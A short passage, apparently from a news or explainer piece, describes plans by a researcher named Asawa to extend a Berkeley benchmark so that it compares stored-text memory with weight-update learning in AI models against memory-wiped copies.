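Nobody has announced a trial on this scale. The closest planned test is the next stage of the Berkeley benchmark, for which Asawa plans longer sequences, open models and methods that update the weights. A version with all three would test stored text and weight updates on the same tasks for the first time. Comparing each with a memory-wiped copy would show how much the model had learned.
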